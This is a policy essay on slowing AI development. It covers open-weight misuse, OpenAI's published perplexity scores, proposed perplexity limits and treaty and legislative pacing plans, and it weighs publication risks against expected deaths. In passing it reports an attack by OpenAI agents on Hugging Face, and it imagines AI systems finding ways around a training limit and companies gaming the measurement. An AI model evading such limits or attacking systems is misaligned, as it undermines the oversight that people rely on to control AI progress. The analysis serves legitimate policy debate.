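The low estimate for finding software flaws in 2024 applied to much weaker models. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful requests, *Media Monitor* reports. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its warning deserves some suspicion, but AISI, a government body, estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking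 by only four to seven months.

Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools and use them. Defenders do still have better tools for those few months, but whether they use them is in doubt, given how many of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found were still unpatched in May. The disagreement about misuse has therefore become the testable question of how fast defenders can repair software before an equally capable open model arrives.

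Several worries became mixed in public debate in July, when reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote that this danger did not depend on whether the weights were open.

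Dario Amodei asked for export controls on chips, action against distillation and mandatory safety testing instead of a ban, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning...* (Constantin, 2026). Safety testing addresses misuse. The other two measures slow particular rivals, which may help the United States keep its lead and certainly helps Anthropic keep its own. They would slow progress at the frontier only if those rivals were driving it. Amodei's September proposal to limit the pace of every leading developer, including Anthropic, fits a worry about speed much better.

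Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority because most capable open models are now Chinese. This could reduce misuse if people chose the safer models and left their safeguards in place, though he acknowledges that users can often remove them easily. It would not slow AI development, and public money for another group of developers might speed it up. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could enforce a ban.

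The two hazards conflict most clearly in a proposal by an engineer who wants more openness to slow AI down. Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026), published the same day as Amodei's first essay on pacing, proposes a law requiring companies to release the weights of every model they offer to the public. Anthropic, for example, would have to publish Fable's weights on launch day, but companies could keep internal and research models private.

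The law could plausibly slow the leading companies, because a company that had to give away each product would earn less from it and attract less investment for the next training run. It would also give everyone access to a model with strong hacking abilities and safeguards that users could remove, and defenders would no longer get the months of warning that Project Glasswing gave them. Companies might respond by selling weaker models and keeping the best ones for their own research, where Gold's rule would not apply. In that case, the public would face less misuse than the law's critics feared, but frontier development would also slow less than Gold hopes.

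## OpenAI's pretraining figures: publishing evidence of speed

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published internal scores showing how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text they had not seen in training. Gold wanted to slow AI by making companies give away their products; OpenAI's release was much smaller but had a similar aim. The scores are commercially sensitive, and OpenAI had earlier refused to describe how it built GPT-4 partly because of competition. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers need such figures to agree on limits.

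### What log-perplexity measures

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Developers grade the predictions with a measure called *perplexity*, usually on a logarithmic scale, and a lower score is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the beginning of the sentence and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The developer looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the whole text. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

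| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| **really** | 10% | 2.30 |
| **like** | 40% | 0.92 |
| **chocolate** | 5% | 3.00 |

The average, 2.07, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^2.07, or about 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 20% would have a log-perplexity of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5.

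OpenAI tested its models on files from its own codebase. The scores are lower than in the example because a long file of code gives a model much more context than three words do. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the scores alongside the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The third column converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token.

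| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, and the first ChatGPT |
| **GPT-4** | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful written reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| **Recent models** | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| **A newer model** | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

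### How much faster the scores are falling

Two days later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of the scores, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

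Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit and described what further data would help interpret the trend. A handful of recent models determine the steeper line because the fit includes so few models. The older line is also unusually flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same despite being nearly three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. So some of the sevenfold jump reflects OpenAI's return to pretraining.

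The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test text is small. The text is also code, and newer models train on more code, which would help them on the test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and got similar results on each. This makes the code explanation less likely, though he could not test OpenAI's own models.

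METR also has evidence of speed that does not rely on perplexity. It measures the length of a task by how long an expert would need to complete it. Cornelißen reports METR's estimate that the length of task an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Why Pachocki published the scores

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so the best way to track progress is to measure pretraining. Tests of particular skills quickly stop being useful because models reach the top scores. Perplexity has remained the same measure for years, and in his view drops in perplexity have reliably preceded new abilities. It would also still work as a measure if AI systems took over much of the research.

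He expects further transformative abilities when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model scoring around 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a thread on the company's internal chat. He thinks something similar could happen to AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

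He therefore proposes that developers promise not to exceed a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning, a method he had already described as becoming less reliable. Developers would then set the next limit. When Amodei called for pacing in September, he did not specify how anyone would measure the pace.

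Pachocki acknowledged that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback.

### Can developers build a limit on this number?

Raw scores from different companies are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. In the example above, suppose another company's model split "chocolate" into two tokens and gave the whole word the same 5% chance. The total would still be about 6.2, but dividing it by four tokens instead of three would lower the score from 2.07 to 1.55, even though the prediction was no better. Under a common limit that ignored this difference, Anthropic would seem closer to the limit than it was.

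OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy, and they are probably right. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem, and Ivanov put his 19 models on a common scale without help from their developers. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily assemble a single dataset for testing every company's models. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a company that trained on it would score too well.

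Cheating is harder to rule out. Under a limit, a company would want its models to look worse at prediction. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would spot this trick at once but might miss subtler ones. To look for those, they would need to read the company's training code and data. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

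The most serious objection is that perplexity misses everything developers do after pretraining. Reasoning training made models far more capable without changing their perplexity. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of capabilities to April 2024. OpenAI's perplexity scores barely moved in the period before and after that date, so anyone watching only perplexity would have concluded that the company had stalled.

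Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress outside pretraining therefore accounted for about 52% of the total speed, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. If leading companies are similar, a strict limit on perplexity would at best stretch a year of progress to about 23 months. Those companies might also move their pretraining staff and chips to later training, which would make the slowdown smaller. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Such a system could then find better methods to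 get around the limit.

They also expect an overhang of better pretraining methods that companies would discover but not be allowed to use, and that thieves or departing staff could carry to a company outside the agreement. They would prefer a limit that also covered research on such methods, but they judge that Pachocki's proposal would do more good than harm, since an imperfect standard can be improved once companies have accepted it.

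Two other problems make it hard to choose a limit. A model's abilities can't be inferred from its score, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. It is also unknown how low perplexity can go. Near the lowest possible value, a tiny improvement in the score might accompany a huge improvement in ability, so a limit that looked cautious could be far too loose. Larsen and colleagues are less troubled by this because they think developers should slow down now, whatever the score.

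### What a rival can do with a measurement

A published training method speeds up other companies directly, because their engineers can use it in the next run. An engineer who reads that an OpenAI model scored 0.76 still has to work out how to match it. The score can speed up AI development only if it changes where people put their effort and money.

Publishing the scores could speed up AI development. Many people had come to believe that pretraining had reached its limits, and Raschka welcomed the scores as the first evidence from a closed lab that it had not. A manager who had moved staff to reasoning training might move some back, and an investor might pay for a larger run. A company that learns it is further behind than it thought might cut corners to catch up.

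These effects are probably small among the leaders. Google and Anthropic already know from their own models whether larger pretraining runs are worthwhile, and they could already use OpenAI's released models. The o1 announcement showed that a method worked very well before any competitor had demonstrated it, whereas the new scores show only that a familiar method still works. A measurement is therefore a much greater idea hazard when it points to something other laboratories are not yet trying.

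Theoretical models of races give some support to publishing. When the more capable developer is only somewhat more likely to win, hiding capabilities can make a race more dangerous than revealing them, because developers may take risks to overcome a lead they only imagine. Openness is more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory, as it might in a race towards self-improving AI.

A measurement, unlike a training method, can also help people slow AI down. Legislators, evaluators and the public cannot train a frontier model, so they have no use for a training method, but they can use evidence that progress has sped up sevenfold. A company is also unlikely to accept a limit on AI development unless it can see that its rivals are keeping to it.

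A rough calculation suggests how small a chance of agreement would justify the risk. Suppose the scores draw in enough extra money to raise effective compute by 2%. Each later capability would then arrive early by

ln(1.02) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.007 years, or just under three days.

A six-month limit that reduced progress to 52% of its usual speed would delay those capabilities by almost three months. On these figures, publishing slows AI on balance if it makes such a limit at least three percentage points more likely. If companies later recovered half of the delay, the increase would have to be at least six points. The 2% is a guess, but the extra investment would have to be many times larger to make publication a clear mistake for someone who wants slower progress and thinks a limit is realistic.

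OpenAI could have avoided much of the harm by giving the scores privately to METR or a government institute. Enforcing a limit does not require publication, because an auditor could hold every company's scores and announce only whether one had crossed it. But private figures would not have persuaded anyone who couldn't see them that a limit was needed, and OpenAI was trying to start that debate.

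### The older dispute about capability evaluations

Safety researchers had disagreed about a similar question in 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR) had to decide how much to publish about its capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Some people worried that impressive results would attract investment and show developers what to fix.

Paul Christiano, who had defended his work on RLHF on similar grounds, argued for publishing more in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He argued that people who work with language models daily already know roughly what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. He also thought the most enthusiastic developers were already spending so much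 that more enthusiasm would have little effect. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

He was less worried about acceleration than most of his critics. Applying the overhang argument again, he guessed that speeding AI up by a day in 2023, through better agents, would slow it by about half a day later. He thought a day near the arrival of very powerful systems was worth perhaps twice as much to safety research as a day in 2023, so the gain and loss would cancel out. This argument is weaker in 2026, because if Amodei is right that the critical period is close, a day lost now is one of the more valuable days. But evidence is also worth more now, because governments and companies are deciding whether to slow down.

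Christiano also thought that faster progress on agents might improve safety, since an agent that works in steps people can read is easier to supervise. A reader who replied to him agreed that sharing information was good overall but expected developers to rely on reinforcement learning over whole tasks instead. Later reasoning models largely fit this prediction, since DeepSeek rewarded R1's answers without grading its reasoning. This undermines Christiano's hopes for agents but not his case for publishing measurements, which does not depend on agents being safe.

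Evaluations can pose a misuse hazard as well as an acceleration hazard. From a report that a model can carry out a cyberattack, criminals can learn which model to use, and a full transcript could show them how to do it. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts and the design of its agents, though Christiano thought it should eventually share much more. A log-perplexity of 0.76 doesn't help criminals, so OpenAI only had to consider how publishing it would affect the speed of AI development.

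Evaluations suit rules about particular dangers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Many such policies rely on if-then promises, in which a company agrees to add protections once its models show a given ability. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has noted that these promises depend on accurate evaluations and warned that evaluations were not on track to fill that role. Perplexity cannot replace evaluations, because it does not show which protection a model needs, but it may give earlier warning that a new ability is coming.

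A more pessimistic objection to both kinds of measurement is that evidence of danger achieves nothing if nobody has a workable plan for responding to it. Pachocki's proposal is an attempt at such a plan. Companies that crossed a numerical limit would have to stop until their monitoring improved. But he named neither the first limit nor a date for it, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

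Other companies also need to publish figures. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores or explain what they would measure instead. Anthropic prefers capability evaluations, but he complained that it had not proposed a specific one. He did not think the figures had to be comparable between companies at first, because the trend across each company's models would show whether its progress was speeding up.

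## Proposals to restrict research that speeds up AI

A laboratory that keeps a training method secret delays it only until another laboratory finds it. Suppose five leading laboratories are working independently, and each would find a particular method after two years on average. If one of them finds it and neither publishes nor uses it, the other four keep looking, and on average the first of them succeeds after

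2 years ÷ 4 = 6 months.

If a rule stops all five laboratories from looking for the method but does not cover a sixth, equally able one, the average wait is two years. If the rule covers everyone, the method appears only if somebody breaks the rule or governments lift it. These figures are only illustrative, because real laboratories read the same papers and hire one another's staff, but they show that a common rule can delay a method much longer than one laboratory's silence can.

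A common rule also reduces the competitive disadvantage of restraint. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 until at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If its rivals had to wait too, Anthropic would not fall behind them.

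### Who would have to stop, and what

The most far-reaching proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. At the end of that month President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law.

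| | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders and Casar's Act | Amodei's principles | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Building or deploying superintelligence, and for a time all advanced development | Training, internal use and release of frontier models | Nothing directly; companies promise to supervise their systems |
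| **Publishing research** | Forbidden on prohibited topics | Not among the listed prohibitions | Not among the five principles | Not among the reported commitments |
| **Who enforces it** | National agencies and international inspectors | A new federal agency | Government agencies or licensed testers | The companies, with outside auditors |
| **Main ground** | Loss of control | Loss of control | Acceleration that outpaces safety work | Safety in general |

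Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Unlike misuse, it can happen without anyone intending it. Acceleration makes it more likely by leaving less time to prevent it.

### MIRI's ban on research

Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used to train models near the frontier in August 2025. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs above 10²².

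A limit on computing power would weaken every year as methods improved. Anyone could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Those chips would need about two years to reach the forbidden size. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in

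730 days ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 9 days.

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to train AI on scattered computers, out of inspectors' sight
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and prohibited work. Countries could not fund, host or share prohibited research. The article's definition of sharing includes "teaching" and "publishing". Each country would set up an agency to punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

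### American proposals that limit building

Legislation proposed by Bernie Sanders and Casar would punish people for building superintelligence, or trying to, with up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. All advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the aim as preventing "machines humans cannot control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders also cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

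The sponsors' summary does not mention publishing, so a professor could apparently still publish a better training method during the pause. Companies abroad could use the method to develop an advanced model, though American companies could not. But the penalties cover attempts to circumvent the ban, and a prosecutor might stretch that to include a paper written to help a company evade it.

Amodei opposes a pause and wants a law that applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes its main requirements. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Once a model passed certain levels of ability, its company could not take it further without matching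 gains in safety.

The most unusual requirement is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Unlike secrecy about a method, this wait would slow the company with the best model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes partly to commercial pressure. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Because the wait addresses acceleration and the pause addresses misuse, Anthropic can lift either one without the other.

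The wait would slow AI research only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of different lengths in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because companies kept using their previous AI system, which was nearly as good. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. A much longer wait would have more effect, and the AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use only AI systems at least nine months old for AI research.

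The White House Accord is weaker still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that the accord creates no binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering some. The promises cover how a company supervises its own systems, not what it publishes or how it protects its research methods. An auditor could report a poorly guarded training method, but would need some other rule to make the company act.

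### Defining the forbidden research

A rule against misuse can name a dangerous item or act. Export controls list toxins, and a DNA company can check orders against the list. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. A better method for training AI is harder to list because it has many harmless uses and its danger comes from speeding up the whole field.

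Article VIII restricts methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. A trick that makes training 10% cheaper does neither, but about ten such tricks a year would add up to the whole improvement that the ban is meant to prevent. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say the ban must cover all research that might make training more efficient. That would close the gap, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary university research.

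One proposal would let an international office revise the categories of restricted research and advise researchers who are unsure whether their work is covered. American officials already make such decisions about nuclear secrets. The office would have a harder job with AI, because it would have to predict which findings will prove useful. For example, few people would have classified Anthropic's induction head study as research on new architectures when it came out.

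Another difficulty is that the Act's definition of superintelligence includes any AI that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. How easily someone can modify a model depends partly on which methods are public. If a researcher published an easy way to strengthen an open-weight model, the model might become illegal even though nobody had changed it.

### Detecting it

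Scher and colleagues think enforcers could watch the relevant people because there are few of them. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum.

Inspectors would also check that developers of medium-sized models used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Voluntary promises not to use a method have no such check. But Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors could miss a few people pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers.

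A more serious gap is research done by AI systems, since the draft lets people keep running existing models. Parekh judges that AI now does most of the work of building better AI while people supervise. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Tracking 5,000 people would miss research done by thousands of AI agents working for one of them. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that a halt should come before AI could automate much of its own development, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Their plan probably needs those more invasive controls now.

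A waiting period is easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each new version of a model, and use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. Anthropic used the same kind of hash for unrepaired software flaws. An evaluator inside the company could compare the models the company's researchers were using with the dates on file. The company could keep training during the wait, which is partly meant to avoid an overhang of unused methods.

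### Free speech and academic freedom

Any ban on publishing would meet a constitutional challenge in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

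Encryption is a closer parallel to AI training methods, because it too is a general technique with mostly peaceful uses. The United States classified it as a military item, which held back private companies' development and use of it until 1996. Scher and colleagues list this as a precedent, but it also shows how much ordinary work such a rule can obstruct.

The proposed treaty's supporters agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that superintelligence is dangerous enough to be an exception. They would start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. To those who fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, they reply that without it perhaps one to ten people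 would control superintelligence. The case for these restrictions is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting censorship and surveillance of scientists to prevent a danger they consider remote.

The American proposals mostly avoid this conflict, because a law can make a company wait before it uses a model without stopping anyone from speaking or writing.

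### Effects on safety research

Article VIII might well have covered RLHF, since it improved the training of general-purpose models. The draft would also prevent safety researchers from training stronger models to study. Scher and colleagues accept this because a long halt would give researchers time for careful work, and existing models would remain available.

They also respond to people who expect AI to do the safety research itself after a short pause. Early systems may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and people may not be able to trust the answers of more capable systems that can. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that researchers learn most from strong models will still see the halt as a serious loss.

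Amodei's waiting period gives safety work a head start. For the first 14 days, Anthropic's safety and security staff may use a new model, but its capability researchers may not use it to improve future models. However, the company decides which projects count as safety, and it has an incentive to include methods like RLHF that also improve its products. The evaluators Amodei wants inside companies could review those decisions.

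### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce this elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore recommend export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join their proposed treaty and, as a last step, possibly disrupting those countries' AI projects by other means. Such disruption could start the kind of conflict that the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

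Amodei thinks the American lead leaves some room for caution, though he says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. He wants to protect it with tighter export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chips that he supports. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

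A national limit could still slow other countries somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse American methods to steal. The effect depends on how much those companies rely on American work, and DeepSeek found some of the main ideas behind reasoning models on its own.

How fast a national pause would shorten the American lead also depends on what Americans publish. If the leading American companies had to slow down while universities and smaller companies kept publishing better training methods, foreign laboratories could use those methods at once and the leading companies could not. The lead would then shrink faster than if the methods had stayed private. A government that paused development without an international agreement would therefore have a reason to restrict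 publication too, and would face the free speech disputes that the American proposals now mostly avoid.

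## Comparing deaths from misuse with days of faster progress

None of these proposals yet stops anyone from publishing a training method, so the people who find one still have to decide for themselves whether to publish it. The decision is hardest when one result carries risks of both misuse and acceleration. One approach is to compare the expected deaths from each, weighting each outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10.

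Suppose a university group finds a way to cut the cost of training any model, including small ones, by 10%. The settings in the group's paper would let a few people with rented chips build a specialised model that helps them plan attacks. The inputs in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Expected deaths from misuse

The expected deaths from misuse are

attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success × years until the knowledge or a defence arrives anyway.

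| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| **Attempts per year** | 2 |
| **Rise in each attempt's chance of success** | 0.5 percentage points, or 0.005 |
| **Deaths per successful attack** | 10,000 |
| **Years until others publish the settings or a defence works** | 3 |

2 × 0.005 × 10,000 × 3 = 300 expected deaths

The estimate is proportional to each input. The last input accounts for what would happen without publication. If another group would publish the same settings in three months, the estimate falls to 25. If the harm is persistent and nobody else would publish for 30 years, it rises to 3,000.

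A typical figure of 10,000 deaths leaves out the worst attacks, so a rare catastrophe needs a separate term, which multiplies its added yearly chance by the deaths it would cause and the number of years. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group would kill about 2.5 million people. With that figure and the same three years, the total depends heavily on the added chance.

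| Added chance of catastrophe per year | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Total with the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000,000** | 7.5 | About 308 |
| **1 in 100,000** | 75 | 375 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 750 | 1,050 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 7,500 | 7,800 |

The catastrophe accounts for most of the expected deaths if its chance is 1 in 10,000, and ordinary attacks add little to the total if it is 1 in 1,000. The group has no evidence for choosing between those two figures, because catastrophic attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from past cases.

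Righetti's own estimate, which covers capable AI systems in general rather than a single method, has the same weakness. He judged that if AI systems could coach science graduates through such an attack, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000, so the top of the range is about 250 times the bottom. The 14,000 is also a median, but comparing expected deaths requires the average, which is higher because of a long tail of terrible outcomes.

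### How many days the method is worth

A 10% cut in cost makes compute go about 1.1 times as far. If better algorithms improve efficiency threefold a year, the method does the work of

ln(1.1) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.087 years, or about 32 days.

The 32 days are longer than the two weeks for the invented training trick because they leave out the growth of computing power. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the next milestone comes only about 13 days early. The full 32 days apply if something stops compute from growing, such as a chip shortage or a legal limit on training runs.

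The threefold rate has reasonable support. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Using open models limits the effect of competition on prices. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure, but it measures how efficiently developers can repeat what others have already done, and its average uses weights the writer chose.

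| Rate of improvement | What a 1.1-fold gain is worth |
|---|---|
| **Halving every 14 months (slow end for Ho and colleagues)** | 59 days |
| **Halving every 8 months (their central estimate)** | 33 days |
| **Halving every 5 months (their fast end)** | 21 days |
| **Tenfold a year (Epoch AI's guess)** | 15 days |
| **Sixtyfold a year (MIRI)** | 8 or 9 days |

The faster the field improves, the less any one method matters, since researchers would soon have found an equal gain elsewhere.

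The effect is smaller still if other laboratories would soon find the method themselves. Suppose they would find it within six months, which is in the range of lead times for real methods. After that, the world would be much the same whether or not the group had published, so the 32 days matter only if AI crosses some critical threshold during those six months, such as the ability to do most AI research without people. If the chance of that is 10%, publication brings the threshold forward by about 3.2 days on average.

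### Could a small head start grow?

The early gain could outlast the six months if better AI helps produce still better AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this feedback with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. Greater capability lets AI perform a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency produces more research from each chip on the tasks AI can already do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover ever more tasks.

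Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on efficiency and on capability, the limit set by human tasks. The return is the number of times either one doubles when researchers double their cumulative effort. If it is above 1, the gain is more than enough to support the next doubling of effort. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, so a self-sustaining acceleration is about as likely as not.

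His long-run formula also shows what a head start is worth. Where efficiency is the bottleneck with a return of r, a 1.1-fold gain raises the speed of progress by at most

ln(1.1) × (r − 1) ÷ r.

At r = 1.07 that is 0.6%, and six months of it leaves a lasting lead of about one day. At r = 2.52 it is 5.7%, and the lasting lead is about ten days. If r is below 1, the early start leaves no lasting lead. So feedback probably adds about a day to the 3.2 days, and at most a week and a half.

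The method might speed up progress less than the formula suggests. Tadepalli's efficiency concerns the chips that run AI researchers, so a training method that uses less compute helps only if the company moves the saved chips to running them. Epoch AI adds that the largest software gains may depend on growing training compute, which would weaken the feedback when the number of chips is fixed.

### What is a year of delay worth?

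Comparing days with deaths requires a value for time. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year cuts the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that saves

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected lives.

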